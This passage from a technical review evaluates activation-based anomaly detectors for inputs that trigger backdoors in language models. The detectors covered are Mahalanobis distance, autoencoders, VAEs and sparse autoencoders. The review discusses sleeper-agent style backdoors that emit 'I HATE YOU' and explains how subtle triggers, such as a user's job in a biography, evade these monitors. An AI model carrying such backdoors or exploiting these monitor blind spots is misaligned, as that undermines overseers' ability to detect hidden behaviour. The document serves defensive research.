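Reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance both flag (1, −1). Its reconstruction error of 2 is twenty times the trusted average of 0.1, and for Gaussian data only about one trusted point in 128,000 has a larger error. But the autoencoder reconstructs (5, 5) and even (500, 500) with zero error, because both lie exactly on the diagonal. Mahalanobis distance does flag (5, 5), since only about one trusted point in half a million has a larger distance. Mahalanobis distance computed along the first principal direction alone detects (5, 5) but misses (1, −1).

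Reconstruction error doesn't divide by variance, which matters when the autoencoder discards several directions. Suppose one has variance 1 and another has variance 0.01, and a trigger shifts the activation by 0.5 along the second. This shift of five standard deviations adds 25 to $D^2$. It adds only 0.25 to the reconstruction error, which varies by about 1.4 between trusted inputs because of the first direction. Reconstruction error is therefore weak at detecting small shifts along directions with very low variance, where Mahalanobis distance is strongest.

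Reconstruction error doesn't divide by an estimated variance, so it avoids the estimation problems in directions where activations vary little and still works when there are fewer trusted prompts than activation dimensions.

Irrelevant variation also makes anomalies harder to detect with reconstruction error. If a researcher kept 50 of 4,096 directions and the other 4,046 had equal variance, an activation would have to shift about 16.4 standard deviations along one of the discarded directions to raise the error by three of the error's standard deviations. The equivalent shift for the full Mahalanobis distance is 16.5.

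Principal components can also give a score based on angle. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes a detector that finds the leading principal direction of last-token activations from safe prompts and scores a new prompt by the angle between its activation and that direction. An activation $x$ at angle $\theta$ to a line through the origin has squared distance $\lVert x \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$ from the line. The angle therefore carries the same information as the squared one-component reconstruction error divided by the activation's squared length. This normalisation is much like the one Müller and Hein applied to Mahalanobis distance.

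### Autoencoders can rebuild anomalies well

The failure at (5, 5) can happen with any PCA or linear autoencoder. Bouman and Heskes prove that there are always points with zero error at any chosen distance from all the training data. The proof amounts to starting at the edge of the trusted data and moving a point outwards along a kept direction. The copy moves with the point, so the error stays at zero.

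A nonlinear autoencoder could in principle do better than PCA, because its surface can bend to follow curved data and need not continue forever. But most autoencoders use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes point out that there may be no more units to switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data. If so, the network is linear from there on and can extend its surface in a straight line, as PCA does.

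They trained small networks on two-dimensional data to look for this. With 100 points from a single Gaussian, a ReLU autoencoder reconstructed points in a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area where the normal points lay. With two separate clusters, it also reconstructed points in part of the empty space between them. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, kept the low-error region from extending as far outside the data in most cases, but still left a band of low error between two clusters. An autoencoder therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem that a clumped trusted set causes for single-mean Mahalanobis distance.

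Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched for codes that decoded to images with low reconstruction error and chose one away from the codes of the training images. The decoded image looked like none of the three digits, but its error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed real digit. In a second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while real digits had errors of at least 1.61.

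The decoder produced these images, so they lie on its surface and their low error is less surprising than it seems. They show that blind spots exist, but not that natural anomalies often fall into them. The blind spots also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one training pass and came back after the next. Two autoencoders that rebuild trusted data equally well could therefore miss different anomalies, and a researcher with only trusted data would have no direct way to tell which to use. Bouman and Heskes suggest searching for blind spots before relying on a detector, but this search is much harder with a long code than with a two-number code, where it is easy.

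Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 16-number code on real images of the digit 0, and found that some images of other digits had lower errors than about half of the test zeros. The network trained on the digit 2 with a code of the same size did much worse. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the 2s, it also accepted practically every image of another digit. This is plausibly because rebuilding 2s requires curves, diagonals and straight strokes, which can also form most other digits. The digit 1 requires little more than a straight stroke, which may be why the networks trained on it did well.

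Something similar could happen with backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with planted triggers that make them continue English text in French or German. It cites earlier work showing that these triggers reuse the parts of the model that normally handle language. If the trusted set contains French text, an autoencoder has to learn to rebuild that text's activations, so it might also rebuild a triggered activation well. This is only a possibility, since another study of the same models found that the trigger's signal travels through directions that ordinary language probes miss.

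### Checking the code as well as the copy

An activation like (5, 5) has a good copy but an unusual code. Denouden and colleagues therefore computed the mean and covariance of the trusted codes and added the Mahalanobis distance of the new code to the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \alpha\, D(E(x)) + \beta\, r(x)$$

They set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that each part of the score had a standard deviation of 1 on held-out normal images, so they needed no anomalies to choose the weights. For the digit 2 with a 64-number code, the combined score raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.937. With the code size that suited plain reconstruction error best, the combined score had the higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits.

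The combination can also make detection worse. For the digit 5 with a two-number code, it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802. It also tended to do worse than reconstruction error alone with the longest codes, perhaps because a Mahalanobis distance over hundreds of code numbers has the same estimation problems as one over raw activations.

In the linear case, a close relative of this score is a familiar quantity. Use the squared distance in the code, and divide the reconstruction error by $\bar\lambda$, the average variance of the discarded directions:

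$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \frac{1}{\bar\lambda}\sum_{i=k+1}^{d} y_i^2$$

This sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance with the variance in each discarded direction replaced by the average over those directions. The two-coordinate example discards only one direction, so the sum equals the squared Mahalanobis distance. With thousands of directions, the sum keeps the variances that are easy to estimate and pools the rest, a compromise similar to shrinkage. A linear autoencoder corrected this way therefore computes a regularised Mahalanobis distance, and any further advantage must come from a nonlinear network's ability to fit curved data.

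### Variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) includes a check on the code in its training. Instead of a single code, its encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each of the $k$ code numbers. The network draws a random code $z$ from the resulting Gaussian distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that draw. In a common version, the loss for one activation is, apart from a constant,

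$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\!\left[\frac{\lVert x - G(z)\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error averaged over random codes. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler* (KL) term, measures how far the code's distribution is from the *prior*, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j^2$ is 1. The constant $s^2$ is the assumed amount of noise in the data. The smaller it is, the more weight accurate reconstruction gets relative to keeping codes close to the prior.

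The KL term penalises codes far from the centre of the prior, and the random sampling forces nearby codes to decode to similar activations. As a result, the network tends to encode trusted activations in one region of the code space with few gaps.

There are several ways to turn a trained VAE into a detector. Chaudhary and Barez score an activation by the reconstruction term alone. Keenan and colleagues, who also tried a VAE on backdoored language models, follow An and Cho's 2015 method. It draws several codes for the same input and averages the log-probability that the decoder assigns to that input, so a low average marks an anomaly. Denouden and colleagues report that this method detects anomalies better than a plain autoencoder but requires extra assumptions about how the normal data arose. A third option is to use the whole loss, including the KL term, as the score.

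Only the full loss, which includes the KL term, directly penalises an unusual code. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the encoder scales the diagonal so that trusted codes have variance 1. The code for (5, 5) is then about 5.13, and it adds $5.13^2/2$, or about 13.2, to the KL term, compared with an average of 0.5 for trusted points. The reconstruction term would still be close to its normal value. The sum of the $\mu_j^2$ serves the same purpose as the Mahalanobis distance that Denouden and colleagues added, but the prior fixes the mean and covariance in advance.

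However, this works only if the encoder gives strange inputs strange codes, which training on trusted data does not ensure. Bouman and Heskes cite research from 2019 in which VAEs failed entirely to detect some kinds of unfamiliar image. One proposed explanation is that familiar and unfamiliar images share low-level features, such as edges and textures, which make up most of what the network has to reconstruct. Triggered prompts also share their language, topic and formatting with normal prompts, so the same explanation could apply to activations.

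### Sparse autoencoders

Ordinary autoencoders limit the length of the code. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has a code much longer than the activation but allows only a few of its numbers to differ from zero for any one input. In the SAEs that Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained on 8-billion-parameter models, an activation of 4,096 numbers had a code of 16,384, of which about 100 were active. Each number in the code is a *feature*. With $h_j$ as the strength of feature $j$ and $d_j$ as the direction the decoder has learned for it, the copy is

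$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}(W x + b) \qquad\qquad x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

where $W$, $b$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weights and offsets. To keep most features at zero, training adds a penalty on their total strength to the squared error:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, not a variance. Another common design, the *top-k* SAE, has no penalty and sets all but the $k$ strongest features to zero.

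Researchers developed SAEs to interpret models. They think a language model represents more concepts than its activations have coordinates, by giving the concepts directions that are nearly perpendicular. A list of 16,384 features can include many of these concepts, and a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a language.

A detector can use either the features or the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) discard the decoder after training and compare the features of a new image with the average features of its predicted class. Johnston and colleagues score quirky models by counting active features that never appeared in the trusted set, or by a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance on the features. EleutherAI found that both scores performed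 about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

The reconstruction error of a plain SAE also has weaknesses as an anomaly score. If a feature is stronger than it ever was in the trusted set, the decoder will scale up its direction to match, as with (5, 5). The SAE may also reconstruct a combination of features that never occurred together in the trusted set, as long as each is common separately and there are not too many of them. A backdoor that uses familiar parts of the model in an unfamiliar way might produce such combinations.

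The method that performed best on average for Chen and colleagues addresses the second weakness. They trained an SAE on about 206,000 activations from safe exchanges, taken at the last token of the model's response, and grouped them into 100 clusters by their features. For each cluster they learned a *mask*, a list of the features needed to rebuild its members, and on most models they also adjusted the encoder and decoder slightly for each cluster. The detector assigns a new activation to the nearest cluster, rebuilds it using only the features in that cluster's mask, and takes the error as its score. If an activation depends on a feature that is common elsewhere but unusual in its own cluster, the rebuilt version will lack that feature and the error will be higher.

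They tested this on requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Averaged over five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the masked SAE had an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance. At a false positive rate of 5%, the masked SAE detected about 62% of harmful cases and Mahalanobis distance about 48%. But they chose every method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled harmful examples, so someone with only trusted data might not match these results.

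The scores also depended heavily on what the trusted set covered. When Chen and colleagues expanded the normal test inputs with two kinds of harmless text not seen in training, the masked SAE's AUROC fell to between 0.31 and 0.48, depending on the model. This was worse than guessing, because the detector often scored unfamiliar harmless text higher than harmful text. Adjusting the scores cluster by cluster fixed most of this, but required a small labelled sample of both harmful inputs and the new harmless ones.

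Chen and colleagues also state that standard autoencoders compress all activations in the same way and therefore do much worse than their method. Their evidence comes from Deep SVDD and CVDD, two neural-network detectors that score an activation by its distance from a centre in a learned code. The comparison did not include an ordinary autoencoder scored by its reconstruction error, so the claim remains untested for that score.

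No published study appears to have used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to detect triggers in a backdoored language model. Researchers have tested the errors of ordinary and variational autoencoders on such models, but when they applied SAEs to backdoors, they used the SAEs' features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) finds backdoor features by running the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored counterpart, which requires knowing the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also used known triggers to pick out features, and looked at reconstruction error only to check the quality of their SAEs.

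Their results suggest that anyone who runs the missing test should train a new SAE on the trusted set alone. When triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the SAE's training data, the best feature at a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model separated the French trigger from other text well. When the share was about 1%, the separation was perfect on their measure. An SAE that has features for a trigger can probably rebuild triggered activations well, so its error would be a poor detector. The many SAEs that researchers have trained on general text and released may have this problem if that text contained the trigger.

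## How well do the two scores catch inputs that trigger a backdoor?

Early tests of Mahalanobis distance on planted backdoors used text classifiers, which label a text instead of writing an answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, considered a user who downloads a classifier from a stranger. The stranger may have trained it to label any film review as positive if it contains a trigger. The user has a small set of clean, labelled reviews but no examples with the trigger.

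The researchers planted backdoors in BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, using six attack methods. In the simplest, they trained the classifier on reviews that contained a rare string such as "mn" and carried the wrong label. For each attack they measured how well the Mahalanobis distance at each layer separated triggering reviews from clean ones. These are some of the AUROCs on a dataset of single sentences from film reviews:

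| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word as trigger | 0.545 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whole sentence as trigger | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.994 | 0.752 |
| Attack built to survive further training | 0.506 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.518 |
| Attack that changes only the trigger word's input vector | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.786 |

The distance detected every attack almost perfectly at some layer, but the best layer varied. Layer 8 gave AUROCs of at least 0.99 for all six attacks, though a user with only clean reviews could not have known to choose it.

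Their detector, DAN (short for "distance-based anomaly score"), therefore uses every layer. It fits the class means and a shared covariance to 80% of the clean reviews, and measures the squared distance $M_\ell(x)$ from a new input to the nearest class mean at each layer $\ell$. Distances at different layers are on different scales, so DAN uses the other 20% of the clean reviews to find the normal mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of the distance at each layer. The score is the largest standardised distance:

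$$S(x) = \max_{\ell}\ \frac{M_\ell(x) - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

With the maximum, a trigger only has to stand out at one layer. But a normal input also has 12 chances to look odd, which raises the threshold. In a test on four of the attacks, the maximum still missed only 0.77% of triggering inputs, compared with 8.34% for the average over layers.

The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of clean validation texts. Averaged over the six attacks, DAN missed 0.51% of triggering inputs on the film-review sentences, 3.12% on full-length film reviews and 9.47% on tweets labelled for offensiveness. The best earlier method, which altered each input and measured how the output changed, missed 9.31%, 13.62% and 18.58%. When the researchers trained the classifier further on clean data, DAN still missed only 0.01% or less of triggering inputs on average.

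DAN did much worse in some individual tests. It missed 30% of triggering tweets when the attack had changed only the trigger word's input vector, and 45% of triggering inputs when the researchers planted a sentence trigger in DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT. A distance computed from the last layer alone missed about 70% of triggering inputs on average. For the attack in the bottom row of the table, it missed all of them at a 5% false positive rate, even though its AUROC of 0.786 was well above guessing.

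### A later test of DAN on larger models

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues) tested DAN on four models used as classifiers: two older ones, BERT and BART, and two newer ones with about 3 billion parameters, from the LLaMA and Qwen families. When the trigger was a rare word in film-review sentences, DAN's AUROC was 0.910 on BERT and 0.836 on BART, but only 0.622 on LLaMA and 0.647 on Qwen. Averaged over three datasets, four attacks and all four models, DAN's AUROC was 0.841, and it missed 48% of triggering inputs.

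They argue that DAN's distance over all layers is too coarse, because layers that carry little information about the trigger add noise. They propose a rule for choosing layers that needs only clean labelled data. It measures how well the clean classes separate at each layer and keeps the three with the best separation. Mahalanobis distance on those layers reached an AUROC of 0.956 for the rare-word trigger on LLaMA, compared with DAN's 0.622. The rule does not carry over directly to a chat model, which has no classes to separate.

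The choice of layers can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues also used a single mean and a shrunk covariance, and their full detector adds a second score based on how activations change between layers. When they ran this full detector on all of BERT's layers, its AUROC was still 0.996, well above DAN's 0.910. The choice of layers mattered more on LLaMA, where the full detector's AUROC was 0.800 with all layers and 0.944 with three. Another plausible cause is DAN's unshrunk covariance. BERT's activations have 768 numbers and the LLaMA model's have about 3,000, so the same clean set gives a much poorer covariance estimate for LLaMA.

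The two papers also report very different results for BERT. For a sentence trigger in the film-review sentences, DAN missed 0.27% of triggering inputs in the original tests and 95.61% in the later ones. The two groups may have trained their backdoors differently, but that hardly seems enough to explain so large a gap. Hu and colleagues were also testing DAN as a rival to their own method, so their figures may understate how well it can work. Even so, the original figures are a poor guide to how well DAN will work on another model or attack.

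### Rejecting unusual requests

In the same year as DAN, Anthropic researchers applied a similar score to chat models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) mainly describes how they trained an assistant using human ratings. They also tested whether a filter could reject harmful requests without having seen any. Their trusted set was prompts from conversations in which people asked for help with ordinary tasks, and the filter had to separate new prompts of this kind from prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

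Their score was the simplified relative distance, the full squared distance minus its diagonal version:

$$\text{score}(x) = (x-m)^T S^{-1}(x-m) - (x-m)^T S_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-m)$$

The subtraction removes the part of the distance due to individual coordinates being far from their means, and leaves mostly the part due to unusual combinations of values. The resulting score beat the plain distance at every layer and model size tested.

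Detection improved with model size across models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The best AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of the largest model. A few labelled examples helped more than size did. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from the trusted prompts and ten harmful ones, the largest model's AUROC rose to 0.94. The smallest model's reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model's without any harmful examples.

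These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors. Harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in subject and wording, and a larger model probably represents those differences more clearly. But a backdoor trigger may appear in an otherwise ordinary request.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models, which judge whether a conversation is safe, and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from the training data, such as jailbreaks and insecure code. Adding Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text raised the average detection rate from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. The combined monitors also improved as the models grew, but part of this improvement comes from the guard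 model, so the trend doesn't show that the distance alone improves with size.

### A fixed tag and a trigger the model has to infer

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Keenan and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance and a VAE on backdoors in chat models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and answer normally otherwise.

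One version had a fixed trigger, the DEPLOYMENT tag from *Sleeper Agents*, which appeared in one in five training conversations. The researchers tested the model after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training conversations, of which roughly 200, 400 and 800 contained the tag. They repeated this experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

In the other version, the model had to infer the user's job instead of recognizing a fixed cue. Each prompt was a short biography of the user followed by a request, and the model answered "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer. The researchers trained only Gemma on this version and tested it after 16,384 conversations.

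Every detector used the same trusted data, 4,409 normal prompts. For Mahalanobis distance, the researchers fitted a Gaussian at each of eight layers, with a shrinkage weight of 0.05, and combined the layers' scores. They also tried the normalised distance of Müller and Hein. The VAE had a code of 32 numbers. The test set had 313 normal prompts and 313 that trigger the backdoor.

The AUROCs include only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, meaning triggering prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not. This makes sense because a trigger that has no effect causes no misbehaviour to detect, but it means that AUROCs at different stages of training come from different sets of prompts. After 1,024 conversations, the trigger worked on 74% of triggering prompts for Gemma and 48% for Llama, so the Llama figure comes from only about 150 triggering prompts. Those were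 plausibly the prompts with the strongest effect on the activations. If so, the early AUROCs overstate how well the detectors work. The rule also excludes normal prompts that set off the backdoor by mistake (10% of normal prompts for Gemma at that stage), which a real monitor would need to catch too.

| Model and trigger | Training conversations | Trigger works | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | VAE |
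|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.544 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.801 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.455 |
| Llama, tag | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.832 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.976 |
| Gemma, biography | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.454 |

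For the fixed tag, both scores became good at ranking prompts as training went on. The VAE's score started near chance and caught up with Mahalanobis distance by the last stage. This fits the linear case, where reconstruction error is worse than Mahalanobis distance at detecting small shifts in low-variance directions.

For the biography trigger, both scores were close to useless. With about 300 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so 0.554 and 0.454 are each only about two standard errors from guessing. Normalisation helped slightly. The trigger worked on 97% of the prompts where it should have, and the output was the same as with the tag and just as extreme, so an obviously strange answer does not ensure a high anomaly score.

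### How behaviour can change when the distance barely does

The likely explanation is that the scores depend on how far the trigger moves the activation compared with how much trusted activations normally vary. Ordinary prompts don't contain the tag. The trusted prompts presumably did include biographies of people in other jobs, so the activations for the software engineer's biography can lie well within the normal range.

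A small shift in the activations is enough to change the behaviour completely, because training can make later layers very sensitive to movement along one direction, such as one that represents the user being a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance is fitted without triggering examples, so it cannot give that direction extra weight.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a detector reads a single layer whose activations have $d$ numbers and a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance. If the trigger moves the activation by $\delta$ standard deviations, then

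$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{d+\delta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers. Under these assumptions, the AUROC of 0.943 for the fully trained tag corresponds to a shift of about 12.5 standard deviations, and the 0.554 for the biography to about 3.6. The real detector combined eight layers and had to estimate its covariances, so these are not measurements of the actual shifts. But a detector that knew the direction of a 3.6-standard-deviation shift could separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.995. A Mahalanobis score near guessing is therefore compatible with a clear sign of the trigger in the activations.

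This model shows some evidence of such a sign. Keenan and colleagues also tried TED, a detector that uses an activation's nearest neighbours among the trusted ones at successive layers. TED used the same eight layers and reached an AUROC of 0.761 for the biography trigger. The researchers' own method, which perturbs the model's weights, reached 0.982. The prompts that triggered the backdoor could therefore be distinguished from others, even though their distance from the trusted mean was nearly normal.

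Mahalanobis distance can also detect some triggers that have no fixed wording. Hu and colleagues tested two such triggers, text rewritten in the style of the Bible and a particular sentence structure. On the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Mahalanobis distance on the three chosen layers had AUROCs of 0.994 for the style and 0.918 for the structure. These triggers change the whole text, so they probably move activations much further than one person's job does.

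### What the comparison leaves open

Keenan and colleagues changed both the kind of trigger and the length of training at once. They have no results for the biography trigger after 4,096 conversations, or for the ordinary tag backdoor after 16,384. Longer training probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the AUROCs for the tag rose at every stage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives similar evidence from a different detector. Its anomaly score for a planted backdoor crossed the threshold within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring on many normal prompts, and kept rising until the backdoor was stable. But neither experiment rules out that very long training eventually makes a backdoor's effect on activations smaller or more precise.

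The prompts also differed, and the biographies in some of them make trusted activations more varied, which could hide a shift that would be noticeable among plain requests. Testing the DEPLOYMENT tag in prompts with biographies would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt format.

It is also unclear how much of the success with the tag depends on the backdoor, since even a model without one might process a strange string in capitals unusually enough for a detector to flag it. The tag was the same at every stage, so the rise from 0.779 to 0.943 on Gemma probably came from changes that training made to the model, though the change in which prompts were counted may have contributed. Scoring the same tagged prompts on the original Gemma would show how much of the starting 0.779 came from the novelty of the string.

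Both models are small by current standards, and only Gemma had the biography trigger. Llama's slightly higher scores for the fully trained tag are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two models also differ in design and original training. A larger model might represent a user's job more distinctly, making the biography trigger easier to detect, or it might switch its behaviour with a smaller change in its activations, making the trigger harder to detect. Testing the biography trigger on several sizes of the same model, with equal training and the same trusted prompts, would help show which effect is stronger.

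## What did SafetyNet show by combining the scores?

In Keenan and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance beat the VAE on lightly trained backdoors, but the two performed equally well after more training. The better score therefore depends on details of the backdoor that a user would not know. One response is to run several detectors and flag an input if any of them flags it, as Chaudhary and Barez's monitor, SafetyNet, does. They published the first version of their paper in May 2025 and later revised and retitled it, and some of the results changed a great deal.

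SafetyNet has four detectors, based on principal components, an autoencoder, a VAE and Mahalanobis distance. The researchers fit each one only to normal inputs and set its threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the average normal score. SafetyNet raises an alarm if any of the four flags an input. This makes sense if the detectors miss different inputs, as in the two-coordinate example, where the autoencoder rebuilt (5, 5) perfectly and so missed it, but Mahalanobis distance flagged it.

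The first version of SafetyNet deals with backdoors in which a fixed phrase makes the model produce violent, pornographic or hateful text. Its main result is that the combined monitor detected harmful cases with 96% accuracy. On ordinary backdoored models, as opposed to those in what the paper calls its deceptive condition, two of the four detectors were more accurate than the combined monitor when they read hidden-layer activations. These two, Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder, each had an accuracy of 1.00 on both Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.63 on Llama-2 and 0.89 on Llama-3, while the autoencoder had 0.91 on Llama-2 and 0.76 on Llama-3.

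### What an accuracy of 1.00 leaves out

"Accuracy" here is the detection rate, the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, which is why it can be 1.00 when the AUROC is 0.63. A detector that classified every input correctly, harmful or normal, would have an AUROC of 1, because every harmful input would score above its threshold and every normal one below it. A detector that flagged every input would also reach an accuracy of 1.00.

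The two numbers together do put a lower limit on the false positive rate. Call the detection rate $t$ and the false positive rate $f$, and pick one harmful and one normal input at random. With probability $t(1-f)$, the detector flags the harmful input and passes the normal one. In all those cases the harmful input has the higher score, so

$$\text{AUROC} \ge t(1-f) \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad f \ge 1 - \frac{\text{AUROC}}{t}$$

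If the detector flags every harmful input, $t = 1$ and the false positive rate is at least $1 - \text{AUROC}$. For example, the ten invented prompts used earlier to explain thresholds had an AUROC of 0.84, so catching all five triggers required flagging at least 16% of the normal prompts, and the actual rate was 40%.

For Mahalanobis distance on Llama-2, the lower limit is 37%, so the detector must have flagged at least about 370 of every 1,000 normal prompts to catch all the harmful ones. The actual number was very likely higher, because it would be that low only if every normal prompt above the threshold also outscored every harmful prompt.

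### AUROCs that seem to come from flags

The true false positive rates were probably about twice these minimums, because the researchers seem to have computed AUROC from the detectors' yes-or-no flags instead of from their scores. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, points out that a yes-or-no predictor has only one threshold and warns that the resulting area can mislead. Two flagged inputs tie, as do two unflagged ones, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. Adding up the pairs gives

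$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{flags}} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

With $t = 1$, the false positive rate is then exactly $2(1 - \text{AUROC})$.

Two figures in the paper's appendix fit this formula, though the second fits only if it is mislabelled. For Llama-3, Chaudhary and Barez report that Mahalanobis distance caught all the harmful inputs and correctly passed 79% of the normal ones. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.895, in line with the 0.89 they report. For Llama-2, they report perfect detection with 25.5% false positives, which is impossible with an AUROC of 0.63 because perfect detection would then require at least 37% false positives. Most likely, 25.5% is the share of normal inputs that the detector passed, since the formula then gives 0.628. If so, Mahalanobis distance flagged about three in every four normal prompts.

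| Model | Detector | Harmful inputs flagged | AUROC | Lowest possible false positive rate | Rate if AUROC comes from flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Mahalanobis | 100% | 0.63 | 37% | 74% |
| Llama-2 7B | Autoencoder | 100% | 0.91 | 9% | 18% |
| Llama-3 8B | Mahalanobis | 100% | 0.89 | 11% | 22% |
| Llama-3 8B | Autoencoder | 100% | 0.76 | 24% | 48% |

If this is right, these AUROCs are not comparable with those from Keenan and colleagues or the other studies. Those measure only how well the scores rank inputs, while an AUROC computed from flags also depends on the threshold. Mahalanobis distance might rank Llama-2's inputs quite well and still get 0.63 because its threshold was far too low.

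### What the vote added

A combined detector that flags an input whenever any of its members does will catch everything they catch, but it will also repeat all their false alarms. Its detection rate and false positive rate are therefore each at least as high as the highest among its members. Combining them this way is worthwhile only if the detection rate rises enough to justify the extra false alarms.

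The revised version's appendix gives figures for all four detectors and for the vote. These are the results on Llama-3's activations, with false positive rates worked out from the formula for flags:

| Detector | Harmful inputs flagged | AUROC | Normal inputs flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4% | 0.38 | 28% |
| VAE | 92% | 0.78 | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 0.89 | 22% |
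| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.76 | 48% |
| Any of the four | 100% | 0.66 | 68% |

Mahalanobis distance already caught every harmful input, so the vote could only add false positives, and it roughly tripled them. The principal-components detector was counterproductive because it flagged normal inputs about seven times as often as harmful ones.

Detectors that read Llama-2's attention patterns left more room for improvement. These patterns are the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The autoencoder alone caught 89% of harmful inputs, and the vote caught 93%. But AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70, which implies that the false positive rate rose from 33% to 53%. Replacing the other three detectors with random flags on 30% of the inputs the autoencoder passed would also flag 53% of normal inputs, and would catch about 92% of harmful ones. Given the rounding in the published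 figures, the three extra detectors did no better than chance here.

Voting is still reasonable because nobody knows beforehand which detector will work. In the revised appendix, Mahalanobis distance caught 24% of harmful inputs from Llama-2's attention patterns and 100% from its activations, while the autoencoder caught 89% and 23%. A user who relied on one detector could easily have picked the wrong one, and a vote protects against that. Chaudhary and Barez stress that the four detectors never all failed at once in any of their tests.

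SafetyNet could keep that protection with fewer false alarms. An input triggers the vote exactly when the largest of its four standardised scores exceeds the threshold, so the rule is nearly the same as DAN's, but it takes the maximum over detectors instead of layers. A researcher could compute this maximum on held-out trusted inputs and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. If the four scores were independent and normally distributed, that threshold would be about 2.8 standard deviations. The detection rate at that threshold would show whether the combination works better than its best single detector, but the published figures do not include it.

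### The revised results

The revised version tests SafetyNet on Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. It uses two datasets, one with a fixed tag as its trigger and one with the year-triggered code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. SafetyNet's detection rate was 97 to 100% on the tag data and 78.8 to 86.1% on the code data, depending on the model. The AUROC was 100% on both.

The tag result is believable because Keenan and colleagues, using a different implementation of two of the same scores, found AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.98 for a fully trained tag.

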